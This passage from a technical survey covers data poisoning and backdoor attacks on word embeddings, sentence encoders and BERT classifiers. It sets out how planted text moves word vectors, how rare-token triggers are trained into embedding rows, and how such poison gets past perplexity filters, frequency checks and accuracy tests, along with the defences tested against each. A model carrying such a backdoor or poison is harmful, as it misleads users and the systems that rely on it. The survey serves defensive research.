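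An attacker may not need the gradient for this. A simple baseline did about as well at raising the similarity by linking the target nodes to nodes that a version of Google's PageRank rated as important to them. For pushing two papers apart in the Cora citation network, adding random links was nearly as effective as adding optimised ones.

#### Damaging the whole embedding

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, had a different goal, to make all of the vectors worse. An embedding with $K$ dimensions keeps the $K$ strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the strengths of the patterns (the table's singular values), the error of the best possible embedding is

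$$\sqrt{\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2}$$

The attacker tries to make this as large as possible, so that the network no longer fits well into $K$ dimensions. The formula already assumes the best embedding for each poisoned network, so the attacker doesn't need to train one for every candidate.

Recalculating the singular values for every possible link would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate them with eigenvalue perturbation, a way of calculating how a matrix's characteristic numbers shift after a small change. They solve $Au=\lambda Du$ once for the original network. Each solution is a pattern $u$, which gives every node a number, and an eigenvalue $\lambda$. Adding or removing the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ then changes the eigenvalue by approximately

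$$\Delta\lambda=\pm\left(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\right)$$

with a plus sign for adding the link and a minus sign for removing it. For example, take a pattern with $\lambda=0.5$, $u_i=0.2$ and $u_j=0.1$. Adding the link raises the eigenvalue by 0.015. If $u_j$ were −0.1, so that the nodes stood on opposite sides of the pattern, adding the link would lower the eigenvalue by 0.065. The program gets from these shifts to an estimate of the error, scores each candidate link separately and picks the ones that do the most damage.

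The estimate leaves out the logarithm in the table, but it still had a correlation of 0.90 with the true error on 20,000 random changes to Cora, with 32 dimensions. The version they used for a gradient attack had a correlation of only 0.11. They also point out that a gradient describes very small changes, while an attacker has to add or remove a whole link. Word counts also change only in whole numbers, so gradient attacks on them have much the same problem.

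Adding 6% more links to a network of political blogs reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used the vectors by more than 23%. Removing links did less harm. Removing the links that the method chose with the matrix formula also damaged a DeepWalk model trained by skip-gram with negative sampling. The table compares the relative change in $F_1$, a measure of classification accuracy, after removing these links and after removing the same number of highly central links.

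| Links removed | Chosen by the attack, matrix version | Chosen by the attack, skip-gram version | Central links, skip-gram version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 250 (3.1%) | −3.59% | −3.97% | −0.65% |
| Cora, 500 (6.3%) | −5.22% | −4.71% | −1.22% |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | −7.59% | −5.73% | −1.16% |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | −9.68% | −11.47% | −2.33% |

These attacks alter a much larger share of the data than the word attack does, because they target thousands of vectors instead of one. Bojchevski and Günnemann also tried to make a classifier mislabel single nodes in Cora, and succeeded for 78% of nodes on average, compared with 34% for random changes. But the attacker could change three more links than the node originally had, which is enough to cut all of its real links and add three false ones. An attacker who plants more uses of a rare word than the genuine text contains is in a similar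 position. Nodes with few links were the easiest to attack.

*VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) later presented an attack that uses the nodes' category labels and ignores how the embedding works. It looks for link changes that make nodes more alike in how often their neighbours share their category, since DeepWalk relies on similar nodes being linked. On three real networks, including Cora and the political blogs, the attack lowered the classification score of skip-gram DeepWalk by at least 13%. An attacker who knows what the vectors are used for may therefore not need a detailed model of how they are learned.

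### Tracing a bias back to its documents

The opposite calculation starts from a finished embedding and identifies which training texts gave it some property. Brunet and colleagues did this for gender bias in GloVe, using a standard test of how science and arts words relate to male and female words. For each science or arts word, the test subtracts its average cosine similarity to the female words from its average similarity to the male words. The bias score is the average result for science words minus the average for arts words, divided by the standard deviation across all the science and arts words. GloVe vectors trained on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles scored 1.14, meaning that science words were more strongly associated with male words than arts words were.

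Removing each article in turn and retraining would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues estimate the result with influence functions. These approximate, as *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) explains, what would happen if one removed a single example and trained the model again. Like Sun and colleagues, they hold the context vectors fixed, so that each word's vector depends only on its own row of counts. If $X_i$ is that row, $X_i'$ the row without the article, and $g_i$ the gradient of GloVe's loss with respect to $w_i$, the new vector is approximately

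$$w_i'\approx w_i-H_i^{-1}\big(g_i(X_i')-g_i(X_i)\big),\qquad H_i=\sum_j2f(X_{ij})\,\tilde w_j\tilde w_j^{\top}$$

The matrix $H_i$ measures how firmly the rest of the corpus holds the vector in place. A rare word has few co-occurrences, and GloVe gives them low weights, so $H_i$ is small and the same pull moves the vector further.

The most influential single articles each changed the bias score by an estimated half a percent or so. One that reduced the bias was headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", and several that increased it were obituaries of male astronomers. Brunet and colleagues could not verify these estimates one article at a time, because two training runs on identical text differ by more than half a percent. Instead, they removed groups of articles, retrained the model and compared the results with their predictions. The squared correlation between the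 two was at least 0.985 for every combination of corpus and test. Removing 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the bias.

They also compared their method with a simpler one that chooses documents by their effect on PMI values. The table shows how much the bias score fell when they removed the chosen documents from the Simple English Wikipedia, which has about 29,000 documents. A fall of more than 100% means the bias changed direction.

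| Documents removed | Chosen from PMI values | Chosen with influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 40% |
| 30 | 23% | 57% |
| 100 | 50% | 147% |
| 300 | 67% | 187% |

This is another reason to think the Wikipedia benchmark doesn't show the worst case. Schuster and colleagues planned their attack from counts too, and these results suggest that an attacker who also uses the trained vectors can choose text much more effectively. So far the better method covers only changes to existing co-occurrences, because its gradient is undefined for pairs of words that never occur together.

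Brunet and colleagues also compared GloVe with CBOW, using the same vocabulary, dimensions and window size for both and without adding GloVe's two vectors together. CBOW still responded less than GloVe when they removed the same articles, but they had chosen those articles for their effect on GloVe, so this doesn't settle which objective is more robust. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, also greatly reduced CBOW's bias score, from 1.35 to 0.11.

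Someone who wants to manipulate the test can target its rarest words. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the least common words in their groups, and moving those few vectors was enough to change the average. A second measure of gender bias also shifted in the expected direction.

These results show how much an attacker could achieve by deleting text, for example by getting certain articles left out of a collection. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls deletion understudied, because almost all poisoning research studies inserting or replacing text.

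#### Influential text without the target words

Some of the most influential *New York Times* articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. Brunet and colleagues attribute this to secondary co-occurrences, in which a text changes how two words are related by changing the words around them.

Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2020), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, extended the method to skip-gram and found a clearer case. They trained vectors on sentences from Wikipedia edits and looked for the sentences that most affected a test of whether African-American or European-American names were closer to pleasant words. Two of the most influential sentences defined "Jewish self-hatred" and "Islamophobia". Neither contained any of the test's names or pleasant words. African-American names were about twice as close to religious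 terms as European-American names, so sentences that linked religion to hatred also affected the African-American names.

Their method can also identify which parts of the training text moved a single word. In vectors trained on science fiction plots, "Kirk" was near other *Star Trek* captains. Summaries of the original series pulled it toward them, while mentions of Kirk in the cartoon *Futurama* pulled it away.

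The same lists can be used to repair a model or attack it. When Silva and colleagues reversed the effect of the sentences that increased racial bias and trained further on those that reduced it, the bias score fell from 0.53 to 0.02 on one set of sentences. When they swapped the two groups, the bias grew. A defender can make this repair only with access to the full training text, which people who download finished vectors often don't have.

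## What poisoned embeddings do to other systems, and whether poison can be filtered

Poisoning the training text does harm only when another program uses a word whose vector the attacker moved. Many programs can share one embedding, so a single attack can affect several of them. Schuster and colleagues tested the attack on a résumé search engine, a program that finds company names in tweets, and a word-to-word translator.

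### Résumé search

Search engines often expand a query with related words, so that a search for one term also finds documents that use a similar one. They can do this by adding the $K$ nearest neighbours of each query word in an embedding. To exploit this, an attacker makes up a word, puts it in a résumé where it looks like a social media handle, and poisons the embedding so that the word becomes the nearest neighbour of a skill recruiters search for. The engine then adds the made-up word to the recruiter's query, and only the attacker's résumé contains it. Search engines give more weight to rarer words, so this match adds a lot to the résumé's score.

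Schuster and colleagues took about 2,000 résumés and 700 job titles from a mailing list for cybersecurity professionals, and used the job titles as queries. They attacked 18 words that were common in the titles, such as "iOS", "devops" and "Python". For each word, they copied 20 résumés that contained it and added a different made-up word to each copy.

With GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the made-up word became the nearest neighbour of 94.4% of the targets, using 661 planted sequences on average. A less cautious plan needed only 211 sequences but succeeded for 61.1%. With SGNS the figures were 38.9% and 215 sequences. (These averages count only the successful attacks.)

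When the attack succeeded and the engine added one neighbour per query word, the median rank of the attacker's résumé rose from 88th to 1st for single-word queries and from 103rd to 6th for whole job titles. With five neighbours per word, it rose only to 10th and 14th respectively, presumably because the other neighbours brought in competing résumés.

Since the résumés already contained the skill, the test measures how far a relevant résumé can rise in the results, not whether an irrelevant one can get into them. The attacker could also have added the skill's real nearest neighbour to the résumé, such as "Android" for "iOS". But this would mean claiming another skill, and poisoning the embedding gave ranks about 2.5 times better.

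### Company names in tweets

A named-entity recogniser marks the names in a text and sorts them into types, such as people, places and companies. If a name wasn't in its training examples, whether the recogniser classifies it as a company depends partly on whether the name's vector lies near those of known companies.

Schuster and colleagues trained GloVe on about 45 million English tweets and chose about 65 one-word company names that the recogniser had not seen labelled as companies. To hide these companies, they moved each name's vector towards those of five common place names and away from those of five similar companies. They tested one recogniser that used only word vectors and another that also used the word's letters and a contextual vector. The table shows how many names each recogniser labelled as companies and as places. The first column gives the maximum number of planted sequences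 as a share of the name's existing occurrences. There was also an overall cap of 2,500 sequences, or 5,000 in the last row.

| Planted sequences | Full recogniser: companies | Full recogniser: places | Vectors only: companies | Vectors only: places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2.5% | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 25% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 50% | 6 | 19 | 1 | 22 |

Even without an attack, the full recogniser missed most of the companies, so the attack had few left to hide. The number of names mistaken for places rose from 4 to 19, which is clearer evidence that the vectors moved where the attacker wanted.

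In the opposite test, the attacker invented a company called "evilcorporation" and tried to make it easier to recognise. To keep the letters of this odd name from affecting the result, Schuster and colleagues gave its vector to the real company names in the test tweets. The full recogniser found 7 of them when they had the vector for unknown words, 13 with the vector from 250 planted sequences, and 25 with the vector from 2,500. (The paper's text describes the target words in this test as place names, but its table lists them as companies, which fits the aim.)

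### Word-to-word translation

The translator uses 5,000 known word pairs to learn a linear map from English vectors to those of another language, such as Spanish. It then translates an English word by mapping its vector and finding the nearest Spanish word. If an attacker places a made-up word next to "cat" in the English embedding, the translator should translate that word as "gato". The attacker doesn't need to know the other language or how the map works.

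Schuster and colleagues tried this with 50 English target words. When the translator got a target word right, it gave the made-up word the same translation 72% of the time in Spanish, 58% in Italian and 51% in German. They argue that more attacks succeed when the translator is better. The German results don't fit this well, because the translator translated 76% of the targets correctly into German and 69% into Italian, but the attack worked for about 20 of the 50 words in each language.

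### Why accuracy tests give no warning

After the attacks on company names, the $F_1$ score changed by less than 0.01 for the full recogniser and less than 0.03 for the one that used only word vectors. Some of these changes were improvements, and Schuster and colleagues attributed them to randomness in training.

The score barely changes because it depends on every name in the test, while the attacker affects only a few. If a test contains 1,000 names and the recogniser misses six more than before, the share it finds falls by 0.6 percentage points. Two ordinary training runs can differ by that much. A made-up word doesn't appear in the test. Word-similarity tests such as WordSim-353 have the same weakness, since they check only a few hundred common words.

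A developer could instead compare each word's nearest neighbours with those in an earlier version of the embedding. But Schuster and colleagues note that neighbour ranks vary between training runs, and that very rare words sometimes appear near words barely related to them. This check would probably raise many false alarms.

### Watching word frequencies

Another simple defence is to look for words whose frequency suddenly jumps. Schuster and colleagues argue that this misses their attack. New words appear in public text all the time, and some spread quickly, so a new word isn't suspicious in itself. In the tweet corpus, 250 planted occurrences would rank a word about 50,000th in frequency, near "frnds", and 2,500 would rank it about 10,000th, near "incase".

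The attack also adds only a few occurrences of each context word. Sequences that put the made-up word beside its target add more occurrences of the target, but they raised its count by at most 13% in the résumé test and 3% in the translation test. A monitor that counts word pairs might notice these sequences. The attacker can leave them out and plant only shared context words, which made little difference in the Wikipedia benchmark, where the median rank for GloVe was 4 instead of 2.

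Frequency checks look more promising against an attacker who wants to hide an existing company. The attack that reduced the recognised names from 12 to 6 could raise a name's count by up to half, while an increase of 2.5% had almost no effect. But a company's mentions can also rise by half when it is in the news, so a person would still have to read the new text.

### Filtering out unlikely sentences

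The plain attack text consists of word lists, to which a language model assigns low probability, so a developer can remove sentences with high perplexity. Schuster and colleagues tested this defence on SGNS vectors trained on two million tweets, using GPT-2 as the language model. The attack was meant to make made-up words the nearest neighbours of 20 common words.

They also tried two ways of disguising the attack text. One padded the lists with a common conjunction, in two variants, and the other built the sequences from phrases already in the corpus. Neither required knowledge of the filter's language model.

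The table's second column shows how much of the real corpus a filter has to discard to catch 80% of the attack text. The last column shows the made-up word's median rank after a filter discards half of the real tweets.

| Attack text | Real tweets lost to catch 80% | Median rank, no filter | Median rank, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word lists | 20% | 1 | No vector |
| Padded, first variant | 50% | 1 | 670 |
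| Padded, second variant | 66% | 2 | 56 |
| Built from existing phrases | 70% | 1 | 2 |

The strict filter stopped the plain attack because, after filtering, more than half of the made-up words occurred fewer than five times, too few to get a vector. It would also leave many genuine rare words without vectors. The filter had almost no effect on text built from existing phrases, although the attacker needed 81 sequences on average instead of 41.

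GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger model might separate the two kinds of text better. But tweets are full of slang and fragments to which any model assigns low probability, so attack text made from real tweet phrases would score like many genuine tweets. Schuster and colleagues also point out that language models learn from public text, so an attacker could poison the filter too.

### Poison that never names its trigger

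Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, designed poison that a developer can't find by searching the training data for the phrase the model treats strangely. To make a sentiment classifier call any text positive if it mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die", they added 50 training examples that shared no words with the title. They chose the words in these examples by estimating how training on each example would change the classifier's answers about the film.

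The classifier then labelled 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive. With examples that did contain the title, this rose to 100%. Accuracy on other text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning either.

Wallace and colleagues compared three defences that require different amounts of knowledge about the attack. Stopping training early can be done without any. The classifier learned its main task faster than it learned the poison, so fewer passes over the data weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy somewhat. However, a developer who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop.

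In the second defence, a developer who suspects poisoning reads the training examples in order of perplexity. Reading 622 of the 6,970 examples this way found 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, compared with the four or five expected in random order. If the developer also knows the trigger phrase, a third method ranks the examples by how close they are, in the network's internal vectors, to test sentences that the classifier gets wrong. This method found 42 of the 50, but required reading 1,555 examples.

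The planted text for word embeddings is easier to find because every sequence contains the word that the attacker wants to move. A developer who becomes suspicious of "evilcorporation" can find all the poison with one search. Attackers can hide the target word by planting only shared context words, but the moved word still appears in every sequence.

An attacker may be able to hide both words. Sun and colleagues brought two nodes together without changing either node's links, and Brunet and colleagues found influential articles that contained none of the words in their bias test. But neither study built such an attack on word vectors, and an indirect attack would probably need much more text.

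Early stopping might also help with embeddings. Schuster and colleagues trained word2vec for 15 passes instead of the usual 5, and GloVe for 50, but they didn't test whether fewer passes weaken the attack. Stopping early could leave genuine rare words with poor vectors.

### Does poison survive the filtering of web text?

Most recent evidence about filtering comes from language models, whose developers draw on many of the same public sources. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in website comments would end up in a training corpus. They inserted short questions and answers into saved copies of web pages and ran them through the open-source filters of a current corpus, Dolma 3. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

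$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed all the filters. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

The filters discarded most of the pages whether or not they contained poison. Only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed, and Graf and colleagues found that replacing those comments with poison had no significant effect on the pass rate. The filters score whole documents. One is a fastText classifier, which averages over all the words on a page, so a 38-word comment on a 1,000-word page contributes less than 4% of the average.

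Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison, such as gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues planted. It would probably break up a planted word list too, but it would also replace the natural word counts that an embedding's vectors are supposed to capture.

#### Looking for the poison itself

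Filters work best when the poison looks unlike ordinary text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, though the attackers had not tried to disguise them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that word-frequency checks and a language-model judge caught every example of a known backdoor attack but flagged at most about 6% of a better-concealed poison.

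Other tests on concealed poison have gone little better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters found none of the poison, and the best had an $F_1$ of only 0.378. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried removing the half of the training data with the highest loss, a method similar to a perplexity filter. This removed 48% of the poison, no better than discarding half the data at random. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found that widely used detectors have significant limitations when the poison contains no trigger.

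All of these tests were on language models, mostly poisoned through fine-tuning examples, so the detection rates don't transfer to word embeddings. The pattern still matches the tweet experiment, where the perplexity filter stopped plain word lists but not sequences built from real phrases.

#### How much poison has to get through

A filter that misses some of the poison can still help if the attacker needs a lot of it, but attacks on language models can need little. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. If a filter caught 90% of the poison, the attacker would therefore need to plant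 about 2,500 documents, however large the corpus.

The same is largely true of an invented word in an embedding. All of its pairs come from the attacker, so doubling the genuine corpus leaves its PMI with a given context word unchanged. In practice, though, the attacker needs more text in a larger corpus. With SGNS, an invented word needed 41 sequences on average in two million tweets and about 215 in the whole of Wikipedia, perhaps because a common target word has more contexts to imitate in a larger corpus. The genuine occurrences of an existing word, by contrast, grow with the corpus and dilute the poison.

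### Controlling where the text comes from

If developers can't recognise poison by reading it, they can still limit who adds text, and when. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that attackers could get poison into Wikipedia's public copies even though volunteers revert most malicious edits quickly. Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before an article was copied would stay in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer reverted it soon afterwards. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

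This applies to word embeddings trained on copies of Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues used a copy from 20 January 2018, and the 2024 GloVe vectors were trained on one from 20 July 2024. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order, or holding back recent edits long enough for trusted editors to revert the bad ones. For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, they also recommend publishing checksums of the content, because someone can buy an expired domain and change what it serves.

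Developers who use word2vec should also shuffle their corpus, because Schuster and colleagues found their attack much more effective when the planted text came at the end of the file. Shuffling removes only this extra advantage, since the attack in their published results worked on shuffled text.

For ordinary web pages, Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flagging comments that appear between one crawl and the next. These measures don't require the developer to recognise the poison, but they remove a lot of genuine text. Reddit alone supplied almost a third of the tokens for one set of the 2024 GloVe vectors. Many new words also first appear in public posts, so an embedding trained without those posts will have no vectors for some words people want to look up.

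## Backdoors in stored word vectors and sentence encoders

An attacker who publishes a finished model, or an altered copy of a popular one, can write any vector directly into the embedding table, without waiting for someone to train on poisoned public text. Because the table is a lookup, changing the row for one rare word doesn't affect the model's output on texts that don't contain that word, so tests on those texts can't reveal a backdoor in that row.

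### How much one row can do

In a model that averages word vectors, the other words dilute the altered row. Suppose the model prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ by a margin $M$ on a text of $n$ words, and let $d=v_a-v_b$. If the attacker inserts $r$ copies of a trigger word with vector $u^*$, the margin becomes

$$\frac{nM+r\,u^*\cdot d}{n+r}$$

To make this negative, $u^*$ must be longer than $nM/(r\|d\|)$. In the coffee example, a single trigger added to the four context words would need a vector longer than 3.54. The longest ordinary vectors, "cup" and "mixer", have a length of 3. With 40 context words and the same margin, the trigger would need a vector longer than 35, which is easy to spot. The attacker could use a shorter vector by repeating the trigger.

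BERT and similar models don't have this limit, because their attention layers can give one word much more weight than the others.

### Embedding poisoning

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) backdoored BERT classifiers by changing one of the 30,522 rows in the embedding table. Their triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", which are so rare that ordinary text hardly ever sets off the backdoor.

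The program inserts the trigger at random positions in sample sentences and labels them all with the class the attacker wants. It then calculates the gradient $g$ of the classifier's loss with respect to the trigger's row $u$. It updates only this row, and rescales it to its original length $\|u_0\|$ after each step of size $\alpha$:

$$u\leftarrow u-\alpha g,\qquad u\leftarrow u\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u\|}$$

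A data-free variant uses text from Wikipedia instead of examples from the classifier's own task. Training on this unrelated text can't ruin the model's accuracy, as retraining the whole model on it would, because the attack changes only one word's vector. To justify the variant, Yang and colleagues prove that a trigger which works in every possible sequence of words will work in any dataset. Nobody can test every sequence, so the evidence that the variant works has to come from experiments.

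The table shows results on three sets of reviews (SST-2, IMDb and Amazon) and two tasks that compare pairs of sentences (QNLI and QQP). Attack success is the share of texts from other classes that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class when they contain the trigger. The last column shows accuracy on clean text after an attacker without task data retrains the whole model instead.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy, one row changed | Success, task data | Success, data-free | Accuracy, whole model retrained |
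|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55% | 92.55% | 100% | 100% | 62.39% |
| IMDb | 93.58% | 93.57% | 99.24% | 98.61% | 50.08% |
| Amazon | 97.03% | 97.00% | 100% | 99.94% | 89.25% |
| QNLI | 91.56% | 91.56% | 100% | 100% | 52.70% |
| QQP | 91.41% | 91.38% | 100% | 100% | 43.23% |

The losses of 0.01 to 0.03 points presumably come from test texts that happen to contain the trigger.

Dilution still matters somewhat in BERT. A row trained on SST-2 sentences, which average about ten words, worked on only 73.11% of Amazon reviews, which average almost 80. The data-free variant avoids this because the attacker can make the Wikipedia samples as long as necessary. One table can also hold several backdoors. On a task with five classes, Yang and colleagues gave each class its own trigger, and all five worked almost every time without lowering accuracy.

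### Why fine-tuning leaves the row alone

People who download a model often train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. This often fails to overwrite the backdoor, because a row gets a gradient only when its word appears in the training text, so a rare trigger's row hardly moves. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, had already used this fact in an attack that altered the whole model. Before training the backdoor, they replaced the trigger's vector with the average vector of ten words associated with the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews.

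Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their altered models for three passes over clean data. The trigger still worked on 98.33% to 100% of texts, even when the attacker had used a different review dataset from the victim. They didn't report this test for the data-free variant.

Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate can weaken some attacks. When Kurita and colleagues raised the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the success rate of their attack on SST-2 fell from 100% to 65.0%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 90.1%. To retrain a suspicious row directly, a user would need correctly labelled texts that contain its word. The user could make these by inserting random rare words into clean training examples, but neither team tested this defence.

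### Contrastive training can poison the encoder

A sentence encoder has many layers above its embedding table, and contrastive training can plant a backdoor there. This kind of training pulls together the vectors of a positive pair, usually two texts with the same meaning, and pushes apart the vectors of unrelated texts. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Apple of Sodom*, poisoned the positive pairs. Let $F(x)$ be the encoder's vector for sentence $x$, and let $\tilde x$ be the same sentence with a trigger word inserted. The loss for the poisoned pair is

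$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(F(\tilde x),\,p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(F(\tilde x),\,F(x_j^+))/\tau}}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and $x_j^+$ are the positive partners of the sentences in the batch. The formula closely resembles the ranking version of NCE, with the rest of the batch as noise. The attacker controls $p$, the vector towards which training pulls the triggered sentence. A targeted attack sets $p$ to the vector of a chosen sentence, while an untargeted attack sets it to $-F(x)$, the negative of the clean sentence's vector.

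Chen and colleagues trained BERT this way on either a million unlabelled Wikipedia sentences or 275,603 labelled examples, with triggers in 10% of them. They compared the encoder's similarity scores with human judgements on STS-B, a standard test. The table gives the correlations, multiplied by 100, for the untargeted attack.

| Training data | Clean text, normal encoder | Clean text, backdoored | With trigger, normal encoder | With trigger, backdoored |
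|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 82.86 | 80.73 | 79.31 | −71.01 |
| Labelled | 86.31 | 86.19 | 85.66 | −82.21 |

The negative correlations are expected when a vector changes sign. In this test, only one sentence in each pair contained a trigger, and $\cos(-v,w)=-\cos(v,w)$, so the most similar pairs became the least similar. If both sentences contained a trigger, the two minus signs would cancel and the score would look normal.

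Classifiers that used the vectors failed similarly. On customer reviews, the trigger reduced accuracy from 88.87% to 19.28% with labelled training. This is much worse than guessing because reversing a vector tends to reverse a linear classifier's prediction.

For the targeted attack, Chen and colleagues chose a sentence praising a documentary as the target. With labelled training, 91.73% to 100% of triggered texts got the target's label on five tasks, but only 57.06% did on a sixth, telling subjective from objective sentences. The classifier for that task had low confidence in its label for the target sentence itself. An attacker who doesn't know how people will use the encoder can't rule out such a failure.

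Chen and colleagues describe the backdoor as resistant to fine-tuning, but they trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed encoder. Their results therefore don't show whether the backdoor would survive further training of the encoder.

The untargeted attack also requires control of the training program because, by design, no sentence has $-F(x)$ as its vector. The targeted attack needs only pairs of ordinary sentences, so someone could in principle plant them in a shared training set. But this attack was weaker when fewer than 10% of the examples contained a trigger, and 10% is a large share to plant unnoticed.

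### Checking a download

Kurita and colleagues point out that a checksum is only as trustworthy as the file's publisher. A checksum doesn't help with a fine-tuned model from an unknown uploader, because there is no trusted copy to compare the model with.

Checking vector lengths would miss Yang and colleagues' attack because the altered vector keeps its original length. The check should work better for models that average word vectors, where a single trigger word in a long text needs an unusually long vector to shift the average enough.

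Comparing the rows with those of the original model is more promising. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, measured how far each word's vector had moved from its value in the original BERT. Common words normally move further during fine-tuning, so they divided the distance $\|\delta_i\|$ by the logarithm of the word's frequency $f_i$ in ordinary text:

$$\frac{\|\delta_i\|}{\log\max(f_i,20)}$$

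On SST-2, the trigger scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1. Their defence resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values. They added it to a method that prunes the model and retrains it on 64 clean examples. That method alone left all seven tested attacks at 100% success. Resetting the rows cut the average success of the three attacks that manipulated the trigger's vector to about 11%. The other four attacks, which trained the backdoor into the whole model, stayed at 100%.

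An attacker who expects this check can keep the trigger's vector small during training. Zhang and colleagues tested their full defence against such an attack. This defence also replaces some of the model's other weights with the original ones. The attack still succeeded 21.85% of the time, compared with 14.19% for an ordinary attack.

The distance check requires the original table from which the downloaded one was made. Two separate word2vec runs can produce equally good vectors that differ by a rotation of the whole space, so the distance between their rows is little evidence of tampering.

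Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word into a set of clean sentences and looking for one that makes the classifier give the same answer every time. Testing all of BERT's 30,522 rows on 100 sentences each takes about three million classifications, which is practical. When Kurita and colleagues plotted each word's frequency against how often it changed the label, the triggers stood out in sentiment and toxicity classifiers. They were harder to identify in a spam filter, where the attack worked only 57.8% of the time. Testing words one at a time can also miss a trigger made of several words.

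In Zhang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, filters that examine each incoming text gave mixed results. ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less probable, reduced the success rate of embedding poisoning from 100% to 20.32%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.55% to 89.68%. STRIP and RAP left the success rate at 100%.

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, describe a defence for developers who suspect that their own training data is poisoned. They train only the embedding layer and flag the rows that change most. They then replace the most changed numbers in these rows with those of the padding token, which carries no meaning. On SST-2, this reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 5.97%, and that of a trigger based on sentence structure from 90.46% to 24.36%. The defence also worked on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

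When the trigger was a whole sentence, restoring the original rows left the attack's success rate at 99.88%, while overwriting them with the padding token's row reduced it to 4.91%. Presumably the layers above had learned to respond to the sentence's ordinary word vectors, so the attack mostly failed only when those vectors were replaced.

None of the row checks would catch the backdoor of Chen and colleagues, because it is in the encoder's other layers and not in the embedding table. The attack still worked when they replaced the backdoored table with a clean one, but triggered sentences got normal vectors when they kept the backdoored table and replaced the other layers with clean ones. The rare-word scan could probably be adapted to encoders by looking for words that reverse a sentence's vector or move the vectors of many unrelated sentences to the same place.

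Attention patterns can also help reveal a backdoor. In the backdoored encoder, the token that supplies the sentence vector attended strongly to "cf" in the last four layers. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, become unusually similar when a backdoored model processes a trigger. Their method uses this similarity to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance.

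### Embedding attacks on current language models

Backdoor attacks that work on BERT may not work on newer models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks that edit a model's weights had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. It lists attacks in embedding space as an open problem. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an embedding-space attack on large language models that lets several trigger words share a backdoor.

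Defences for these models increasingly target more than the embedding table. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoors in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters shared internal features. Suppressing these features made attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the behaviour the attacker wanted even without a trigger.

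A newer attack on the table exploits the way developers combine models with different vocabularies. If a "donor" model has a token that the "base" model lacks, the base needs a vector for it. A common solution, called tokenizer transplant, writes the donor's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors of tokens that both models have, then applies the same weights to the base's vectors:

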